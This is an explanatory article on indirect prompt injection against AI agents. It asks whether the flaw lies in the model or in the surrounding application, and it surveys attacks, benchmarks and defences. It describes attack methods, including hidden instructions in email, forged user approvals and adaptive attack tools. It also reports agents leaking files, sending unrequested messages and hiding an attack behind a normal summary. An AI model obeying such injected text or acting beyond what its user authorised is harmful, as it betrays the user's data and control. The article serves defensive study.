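# Whether attacks through agent tools are model vulnerabilities or application vulnerabilities

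## How an attack through an agent's tools works, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions in other software, such as searching the web, changing a file or sending an email. To do useful work, the agent has to read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages and incoming mail. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and sometimes the agent carries them out against its user's interests. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they disagree about where the flaw lies. Some place it in the model, which followed instructions from the wrong person, while others place it in the application, meaning all the software around the model, which gave an unreliable component the power to do harm. The answer affects who has to fix the flaw, what they patch, and how such flaws are counted.

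### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network, meaning its weights (a very large set of numbers) and the behaviour they produce. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from a context to an output, which is adequate here. The model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot access a mailbox or open a file.

Everything else in the product is the application. Its central piece is the harness, the code that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. The word is recent and people use it loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four requirements. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model an interface to an outside environment, and manage what enters and leaves the model's input. It must also contain at least one control (a limit, a check,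 a piece of ordinary code) that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Macedo counts a system without such a control as only a demo, because it relies on the model to comply.

A tool is an operation that the application offers to the model, with a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The application's code runs the operation and produces a tool return, such as the text of an email, a list of files or a web page. The harness then sends the whole conversation to the model again, with the call and return added at the end, and the model produces its next output. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it.

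Permissions are separate from tools. A permission is an action the application lets the agent take, or data the application lets it access. An email tool might come with permission to write to anybody, or only to people in the user's address book, and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

Suppose an email assistant can read the inbox, search the user's files and send mail. Its developer set no narrower limits, so it can reach every message and file and write to any address. The user asks it to summarise the unread mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine enquiry but contains an instruction to the assistant to find the user's bank statements and send them to an outside address. This is an injected instruction, text that an attacker places in material the agent will read, in the hope that the model will obey it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes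 a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer the night's email and it ends up sharing bank statements with the sender of one of the messages.

### Five links from the stranger's message to the harm

For the statements to leave the user's account, five things have to happen in order.

1. The attacker places the text. In this case that takes nothing more than the user's email address. Other agents offer other openings, such as a web page, a shared document or a comment in a software package. The act is the attacker's own, although the application determines which outside sources the agent takes in.

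2. The harness puts the text into the model's input. The model has output a call to read the inbox, and the harness fetches the unread messages and adds them to the conversation as a tool return. The stranger's words now sit in the same input as the developer's rules and the user's request. In Anthropic's interface the tool return even travels inside a message with the user's role, though in a block that marks it as a tool result. All of this is the application's doing, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this part of the harness the entry point for indirect prompt injection.

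3. The model treats the text as an instruction. It ought to have treated the passage as something to report, since "a stranger is asking for your bank statements" would be a useful line in a summary. Instead its output starts to pursue the stranger's request. This link belongs to the model. It does not hold every time: Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, cite a benchmark in which injections succeeded against an agent running GPT-4, by now an old model, in roughly one case in four.

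4. The model issues a tool call. It outputs a request to search the files for bank statements and, once the results have come back, a request to send them to the stranger. Both requests are still only text. The choice of tool and the arguments are the model's output, so this link is the model's as well.

5. The application executes the call. The harness takes the address and the attachments out of the request, applies whatever checks the developer wrote (here there are none) and sends the mail. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, treat this step as a boundary in its own right, because a well-built system can still check, delay or block an action there before it has any effect outside.

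The attack takes two passes through the loop. In each, the model issues a call that serves the attack and the application executes it. The file search puts the bank statements in the model's input but does no damage by itself. Only the outgoing message breaches the user's confidentiality. Afterwards the model may well write the summary the user wanted, which would help conceal the attack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition in which attackers tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and had some success against every model in the competition.

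Researchers often study these attacks through email, which is a realistic setting. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a public challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls in an email assistant, revising their attempts as they learned what failed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's own browser agent, in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

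The model's links and the application's links belong to different layers of software, but not always to different companies. For most tools, a developer who builds on Anthropic's model writes the code that executes the call. For web search, web fetching and some others, Anthropic executes the call on its own servers and feeds the result back to the model before the developer sees anything. Anthropic then performs the application's links of building the input and executing the call, even though it also makes the model. Training can also tie the two layers together. Anthropic trains its models on the exact formats of a handful of common tools, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes reports of models tuned for a particular harness. The same paper finds that the layers otherwise change largely independently, with harness code changing much faster than developers retrain models.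 A harness update can alter which tools the agent has and how their results reach the model without changing the model's weights, so the email assistant could become exploitable, or stop being exploitable, overnight.

### Where the idea came from, and how it differs from jailbreaking

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. It described how attackers could deliver the injected text and what they could gain, and it demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on the researchers' own test applications. One of those applications could read email, look through an address book and send messages. An injected email made the model forward the same injection to the user's contacts, so it spread like a computer worm.

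Greshake and colleagues observed that, until then, people who attacked language models had mostly been attacking their own sessions. In this kind of attack, called jailbreaking, a user words a request to get past the restrictions set by the model's maker, for instance to obtain dangerous information. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, and the user is usually the victim.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap, because an attacker may put jailbreaking language into an injected instruction. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but complied when the same sort of text arrived through a web page. Some cases are borderline, as when a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat without noticing the extra text that came with it. But an injected instruction need not ask for anything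 forbidden. The email assistant properly searches files and sends attachments every day. These actions are wrong in an attack because a stranger asked for them and the user did not, so a filter that looks only for dangerous content could let the whole exchange through.

### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, incident

Much of the dispute is about what people mean by a vulnerability. Computer security has fairly settled terms that distinguish a weakness, which is a type of flaw, from a vulnerability, which is a flaw of that type in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as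 an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same definition also refers to conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down.

An exploit is what takes advantage of the vulnerability. IEEE's *Exploit* allows it to be code, data or a sequence of commands, and in the email case it is a passage of ordinary prose. An incident is an event in which harm or a breach of a security guarantee happened or nearly happened. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, give a working definition that covers any occurrence which "actually or imminently jeopardizes" an AI system or the information on it, and they list prompt injection among the examples. The email case would still have been an incident if an approval prompt had stopped the bank statements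 just before they were sent.

In the assistant's case, the stranger's message is plainly the exploit, and the loss of the statements is plainly the incident. The vulnerability is harder to place, because the definition requires a product and there are at least two candidates. The assistant is a product, and the model inside it arguably is too, since its maker may sell it to many other developers.

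The chain of events doesn't settle the matter either, since breaking any one of the five links would have protected the bank statements. OpenAI makes a similar point using source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. MITRE uses the term "composite" for a flaw that consists of several weaknesses which must all be present at once. Calling every such attack a composite would still leave open who should receive the bug report, because the model and the application often have different owners.

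### The two positions

One position is that the flaw is in the model. The user wanted an assistant that could read mail, find files and send messages, and the harness handled each message and call as its developer had programmed it to, but a stranger's text redirected the model. Syed and colleagues describe prompt injection this way, as an attack on a basic weakness of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their input. On this view, the proper fix is a model that does separate them. The company that trains the model is responsible for that fix, and every product that uses the model shares the flaw until then.

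The other position is that the flaw lies in the application. Developers know that models sometimes follow the wrong instructions, so a developer who lets a model's output send any file to any address without a check has built an insecure product. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program with legitimate authority into using it. Jing and colleagues argue along these lines that designers should enforce the boundaries around an agent in the structure of the system rather than leave them to instructions in the prompt. On this view, the company that builds the product is responsible for fixing it by narrowing permissions and adding checks before execution. A second product that runs the same model with tighter limits may not be vulnerable.

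## Why obeying injected instructions can be called a model flaw

The first reason to blame the model is that it acts against its maker's intentions. OpenAI ranks the text in its models' input by source, with its own system messages first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and tool returns last. GPT-5's system card describes such a chain of command, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), and makers typically use dedicated training to enforce it. So when the email assistant searches for bank statements because a stranger's message told it to, the model breaks a rule that its maker wrote and trained it to follow. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, and the maker's written ranking is such a policy.

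The error is also in the weights, so a browser agent, a coding agent and an email assistant that run the same model can all make it, although the harm depends on what each has permission to do. The developers of those products usually cannot correct it, because they use the model through its maker's interface and have no access to the weights. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) sets training-based defences aside for that reason. However, anyone with the hardware can retrain a model whose weights are openly published, and most of the experiments below use such models.

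One objection is that intending a model to ignore injected instructions does not make this feasible. If no training could teach a model to ignore them, the mistake would lie with the developer who relied on it to do so. The argument's strength therefore depends on why models obey these instructions and how far training can prevent it.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness adds role tags to show where the developer's text, the user's text and each tool return begin and end, but these tags are also tokens in the sequence. Nothing in the computation prevents text inside a tool tag from acting as an instruction. The model responds to such text differently only because it learned to do so in training.

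Other computer systems separate instructions from data more firmly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: engineers found ways to stop SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into ordinary input, and modern processors can mark regions of memory as data that they will not execute. Language models have no equivalent, partly because their makers built them to follow instructions anywhere in the input.

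In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used models' internal activations to measure how much role tags influence them. They took neutral passages of web text, wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag the model had seen. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on text from 200 real conversations. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. This means the models' internal representation of who was speaking depended mainly on how the text sounded.

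How strongly a model registers injected text as user text predicts whether the attack works. Ye and colleagues embedded one fixed command, to send out a private file, in web pages under many different framings, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent asked to summarise the page. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Their classifiers covered only four models, none larger than 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently. But the finding suggests that a model can resist an injection either by registering that the text came from a tool or by recognising a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rely mostly on recognition, which fails when the attack is new.

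The application also plays a part, since the harness applies the tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a model trained to rank its sources will give more weight to any text with a high-ranking tag. If a harness put a stranger's email under the user's tag and the model obeyed it, the model would be doing what it was trained to do. The argument for a model flaw therefore applies only when the label was correct.

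### A measure of separation

Zverev and colleagues also supplied a formal definition of what models lack. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. Take a task prompt *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short text that reads like a task of its own. The model's separation score is

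$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here the plus sign joins two texts, *D* measures how much two distributions differ, and the expectation averages over triples of task, data and probe drawn from a distribution *p*. The first term inside *D* is the model's behaviour with the probe in the data, and the second is its behaviour with the probe in the instructions. A model that simply concatenated its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero. If a model never executed anything in its data, it would normally behave very differently in the two cases and so score high.

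Nobody can calculate this directly, since the set of possible outputs is far too large. The practical version gives each probe a witness, a word that will almost certainly appear if the model executes the probe and almost certainly won't if it doesn't. In one example the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch. The probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". With *n* examples, where *w* is the witness, *y*ᴵ the output with the probe among the instructions and *y*ᴰ the output with the probe among the data, the score is

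$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}(g) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{w_i \in y_i^{I} \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^{D}\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{w_i \in y_i^{I}\}}$$

The metric is the share of probes the model ignores when they appear in the data, counting only the probes that it executes when it should.

The models that Zverev and colleagues tested are now outdated. GPT-4 scored 20.8% on their 9,160 examples, and 95.3% once the prompt explained which part was data. Fine-tuning raised the average of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but those models then executed only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to execute, down from 67.8%. The measure is still used, and is the main one in *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture.

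The definition helps the case for a model flaw because it does not require an attacker. In the paper's opening example, an email client is told to summarise the user's mail and ignore any requests in it. A message from someone called Daniel invites the user to a team event and asks for an email confirming receipt, and the client sends one. The model mistook a request it should have reported for one it should carry out, even though Daniel meant no harm and used no exploit.

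But the definition counts every executed instruction in the data as a failure of separation, even one that the user would have wanted the agent to carry out.

### Training a model to rank its sources

The first attempts to train models not to make this error date from 2024. StruQ put instructions and data in separate blocks, delimited by reserved tokens, and fine-tuned the model to follow only the instruction block. Its successor, SecAlign, used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that followed the user's instructions over the one that followed the injection. Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages take priority over user messages and user messages over tool outputs, and trained a model on conflicts between them.

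Defences of this period often did very well against a fixed list of attacks but failed against adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after each failure. *AutoPI* (2026) recounts a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. In another study, attackers who could inspect the system's internals got past all eight of the agent defences they tried in more than half of their attempts. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attack tool that improves through reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded when an attack works. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a later model in the SecAlign line, its single-attempt success rate averaged 87%, and 99% after training on more varied examples.

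Newer training copies this feature of the attacks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini against an opponent that adapts. They first state the ranking as a rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go down the ranks from system to developer to user to tool, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions at rank *i* allow. Then

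$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So the model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it.

During training, a second language model plays the attacker. It writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN, tests it on the current version of the model, and revises it until its budget runs out. Code then checks whether the model's response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction and rewards the model accordingly. Guo and colleagues used code because a language model acting as judge can be fooled. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of these as failures, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

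The training worked well, though not completely. OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models, offered bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task the second time. On OpenAI's fixed internal set of agent injections, the model's resistance rate rose from 44% to 100%. The retrained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. However, the human attackers worked on the same types of tasks as those used in training, such as extracting a PIN, and not on agents with mailboxes. And when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose throughout its training.

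Taken literally, the rule also has a gap, because it overrides an instruction in a tool return only if that instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one. "Find the bank statements and send them to this address" does not conflict with "summarise my unread mail", because the assistant can do both. To stop the attack, the model has to learn that tool returns carry no authority, either from a higher-ranking instruction or from its training.

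*SecPO* (October 2026) describes a training method that cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, by about a factor of ten and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. An attack of this kind still succeeded after the training. The user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. Text injected into the project's README file made a second task look like part of the repair, by stating that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a small program that used a weak method of scrambling data. The agent repaired the installation and also wrote the program.

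### The PIPETTE study

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that training a model on more attacks does not always make it better at resisting them. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

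They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither had seen in training. One attack used fixed texts that imitate the markers between roles. The other two were adaptive searches, in which a language model rewrote the injection up to about 250 times per task. Under the worst of the three attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the injection on 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller one did so on 27.5%. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this is 19 tasks against 11.

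These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, since He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The evidence that the larger collection did worse is also limited. It gave the worse result in three of the study's four set-ups, which also covered a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded correct behaviour. But outside the headline case the differences were only one or two tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points. The study does clearly show that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence.

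He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. An attack tool is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it has found a good trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep using it on task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure surface differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

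To measure variety of technique, He et al. had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen3-4B, the grade for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at around 0.2, and the grade for PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers have not checked these grades against human judgement and do not claim to have ruled out other causes.

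The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool a bonus when a successful attack uses a technique that the existing collection does not cover. It produced 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, with a coverage grade of about 0.6. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the worst-case rate was 20.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks reduced it to 2.5%, which is one task, but made the model slightly worse at its ordinary work.

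PIPETTE's second half is a training method intended to avoid that loss. If a model receives only one mark for a whole task, it may learn to give up whenever a tool return looks suspicious, which stops the attack and the user's task together. PIPETTE trains the agent to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts: whether the latest tool return contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It also gives a separate reward for each token *y* of the agent's output,

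$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey the injection})}$$

The researchers can calculate this during training because they know where they put the injection. A token gets a positive reward if a warning would have made the model more likely to produce it.

He and colleagues tested the complete system against adaptive attacks on three models, not including Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks on which the stronger of the two searches succeeded.

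| Model | No added defence | Earlier training-based defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B had a 92.5% failure rate even though OpenAI had already trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. On average, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the PIPETTE versions of the two smallest models. The retraining did not make them overcautious. Without any attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

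This is good evidence that much of the error comes from the weights. The tools and permissions stayed the same across the columns, and retraining alone cut Qwen3.6-27B's hijacked tasks from 28 to two. A stronger attacker could cause more failures, as happened with several of the 2024 defences that had looked just as good. The attacker here was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts were not aimed specifically at PIPETTE. The practice and test tasks also shared some tools and attacker goals.

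### Attacks that contain no command

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) raises a deeper objection, which is that some attacks contain nothing a model could recognise as an instruction. Abdelnabi co-wrote the 2024 paper that defined separation, but now argues that it is the wrong goal for autonomous agents. Suppose that an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden order. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore the true ones.

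The paper uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the authority for sharing it, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the user's assistant to reply, and the other said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Two injection-detection filters did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. The researchers then gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B and to a version hardened with SecAlign training, under a user request that did not authorise sending anything. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the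 emails that claimed authority, and the hardened one to 88.2%.

Both models failed mostly by sending mail that nobody had asked them to send, even when the incoming email made no false claim of authority. The ordinary model answered 49.8% of these neutral emails and the hardened model 85.1%, and the false claim added only three or four percentage points for each. The paper suggests that SecAlign's training may have clashed with the system prompt, which allowed the agent to act under certain conditions. The hardened model's higher failure rate is a warning about that model, but little evidence about training in general.

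Their strongest experiment used an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running the same model, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three runs. As before, the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacker was not allowed to use phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" or address any command to the assistant. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, whereas the original emails had succeeded in 0.67%. It usually forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it further down the thread, with a casual remark that the assistant handles such replies. In one case the assistant had flagged the original email as a prompt injection, but took the forged quotation for the user's own words. Without further changes, the emails also worked on other companies' leading models of the time, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases.

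Two more experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user put an assistant in charge of a certain kind of task, and a colleague then asked it to do something outside that role. Three leading models complied 30% to 36% of the time when they had no record of earlier requests, and 7% to 25% of the time when they did. In the second, a colleague's email asked for both a permitted task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message 65% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

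### Whether the conclusion follows

The paper supports the claim in its title with a short proof. It involves two situations that look the same to the agent. In one, an action is right, and in the other, an attacker has made it look right. The agent must therefore take the action with the same probability *p* in both. This means it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, regardless of the model or its training.

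The proof is correct and would apply equally to a human secretary, but it does not show how often an agent meets such a pair of situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and does not apply when a reliable check can tell the two situations apart. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the proof does not establish that it will.

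The 96.7% result does not establish it either. In those scenarios the agent had the user's actual request, which was only for something like a summary, and the forged quotation arrived in somebody else's email. A model that accepted authorisation only from the user's own turn in the conversation would have refused every time, without having to work out whether the quotation was genuine. This is essentially the second check that PIPETTE trains, under which a tool return can supply facts for the user's goal but cannot authorise a new one. Because He and colleagues did not specifically test forged approvals, it is unknown how well their models would follow the rule under this kind of pressure. The agent would also refuse when the quotation was real, so the user would have to repeat the permission, but that is often a small inconvenience when the task is sending a confirmation email.

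The set-up also ruled out the easiest defence, which was to ask the user. The system prompt told the assistant to act directly when it judged an action appropriate, and not to ask whether it should send. The proof likewise gives an agent only two choices, to act or to hold back. An agent that can ask "did you approve this?" has a third, and the answer may distinguish the two situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that asking the user or consulting records can settle particular cases, but add that each method covers only some of the contexts an attacker could invent. An agent that asked about everything would also be of little use. But whoever wrote the prompt chose to ban asking, so the measured success rate depends on that assistant as well as on its model.

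The objection is much stronger where the user wants the agent to act on what other people say. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that existing defences neglect such tasks, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that classifying an injection requires knowing the user's task and the system around it. For example, a finance manager might tell an agent to pay any refund that the head of department has approved, and a stranger's email might falsely report an approval. If the agent pays, it has followed the manager's instruction and used the email only as information, so it has kept instructions and data apart as the 2024 definition requires. Its mistake is factual, because its input didn't include whether the head of department had really approved the refund. Changing the weights could not have supplied that fact, but the agent could have been given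 it through a lookup in the department's approval records.

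## Why granting the permissions can be called an application flaw

Someone who blames the application can accept the whole case against the model and argue from it. Developers know that a model that reads strangers' text will sometimes obey that text. Even the models trained with PIPETTE obeyed some injections. A developer who gives such a model authority over something valuable therefore has to plan for its errors. The harm also requires both the error and the authority, and the email assistant's developer chose to grant permissions far beyond what a summary needs.

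OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives business customers similar advice. It describes instructions alone as a weak defence and recommends limits that still hold when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. It also holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. This view benefits OpenAI as a seller of models, but it may still be right.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the developer had a choice about granting the permissions. A developer could remove file search from a tool that only summarises mail without making it less useful. But an assistant meant to find files and send them to people could not do its job without those permissions. How much blame the grant deserves therefore depends on how much authority the work needed, and on whether any design can keep the agent useful while making the model's errors harmless.

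### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The classic case of a harmful permission is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write to the files in that directory, which included the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

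Hardy concludes that the compiler's code was not to blame, because it had been correct and "became wrong" when staff added the permission. The code could not reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject files in SYSX either, since that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.

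The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one on.

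The email assistant is in a similar position because it acts with the user's authority over the mailbox and files, while a stranger's text determines what data it fetches and where it sends that data. Hardy's story shows that changing a secure program's permissions can make it insecure even if its code stays the same. However, Hardy didn't fault the compiler, which handled file names exactly as its programmers intended, whereas a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email departs from what its maker trained it to do. The comparison therefore supports calling the permission a flaw, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the model.

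### Why prompt injection lacks SQL injection's fix

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied Hardy's idea to language models in December 2025. David C, a technical director at the centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C thinks many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because they know SQL injection so well.

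SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the data so that the database cannot run data as a command. A developer who treats prompt injection as the same kind of bug may look for an equivalent fix, or believe a vendor who claims to have one. David C argues that there may never be one, because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Training, marking the data and detecting attacks can each make an attack less likely to succeed, but none can guarantee that it fails.

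Developers should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model could gain direct use of its tools, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code. When a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's, according to a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that had opened a stranger's email could then do only what the developer would let the stranger do. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

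The lack of a built-in boundary is a reason to doubt any guarantee that a model will resist attacks, but it does not show that training can't make failures very rare. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that even stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is persuasive when an attacker could steal a bank statement, but less so when the agent can only put newsletters in the wrong folder.

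The NCSC's argument also rests on the fact that models don't reliably separate instructions from untrusted text, which the other side could cite as proof of a model flaw. David C still classes prompt injection as an application vulnerability and says it occurs when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted text, then treat the response as though the model had reliably kept the two apart.

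### Granting less

The oldest remedy is least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its job requires. To summarise unread mail, the assistant needs only permission to read that mail. The application could add permission to send when the user asks for a reply, and withdraw it afterwards. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task. It also advises companies to treat each tool connection as giving the agent power, since one service may let it search records, change them and send them outside the company.

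OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent asked by a developer to fix a bug. Text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the repository's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the model may obey the text without affecting the live product. The agent could still waste time or propose something harmful.

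*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits against an adaptive attacker. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, reduced this to 7.7%. Across the models tested, it lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack. A filter called PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but only 72% of the adaptive ones. Rewording helps an attacker less against Progent because limiting tool calls does not depend on recognising the attack. Six rounds is not many, though, and a more persistent attacker would probably do better against both defences.

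Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
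- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, either by human approval or by some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the matching part of Willison's trifecta because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one.

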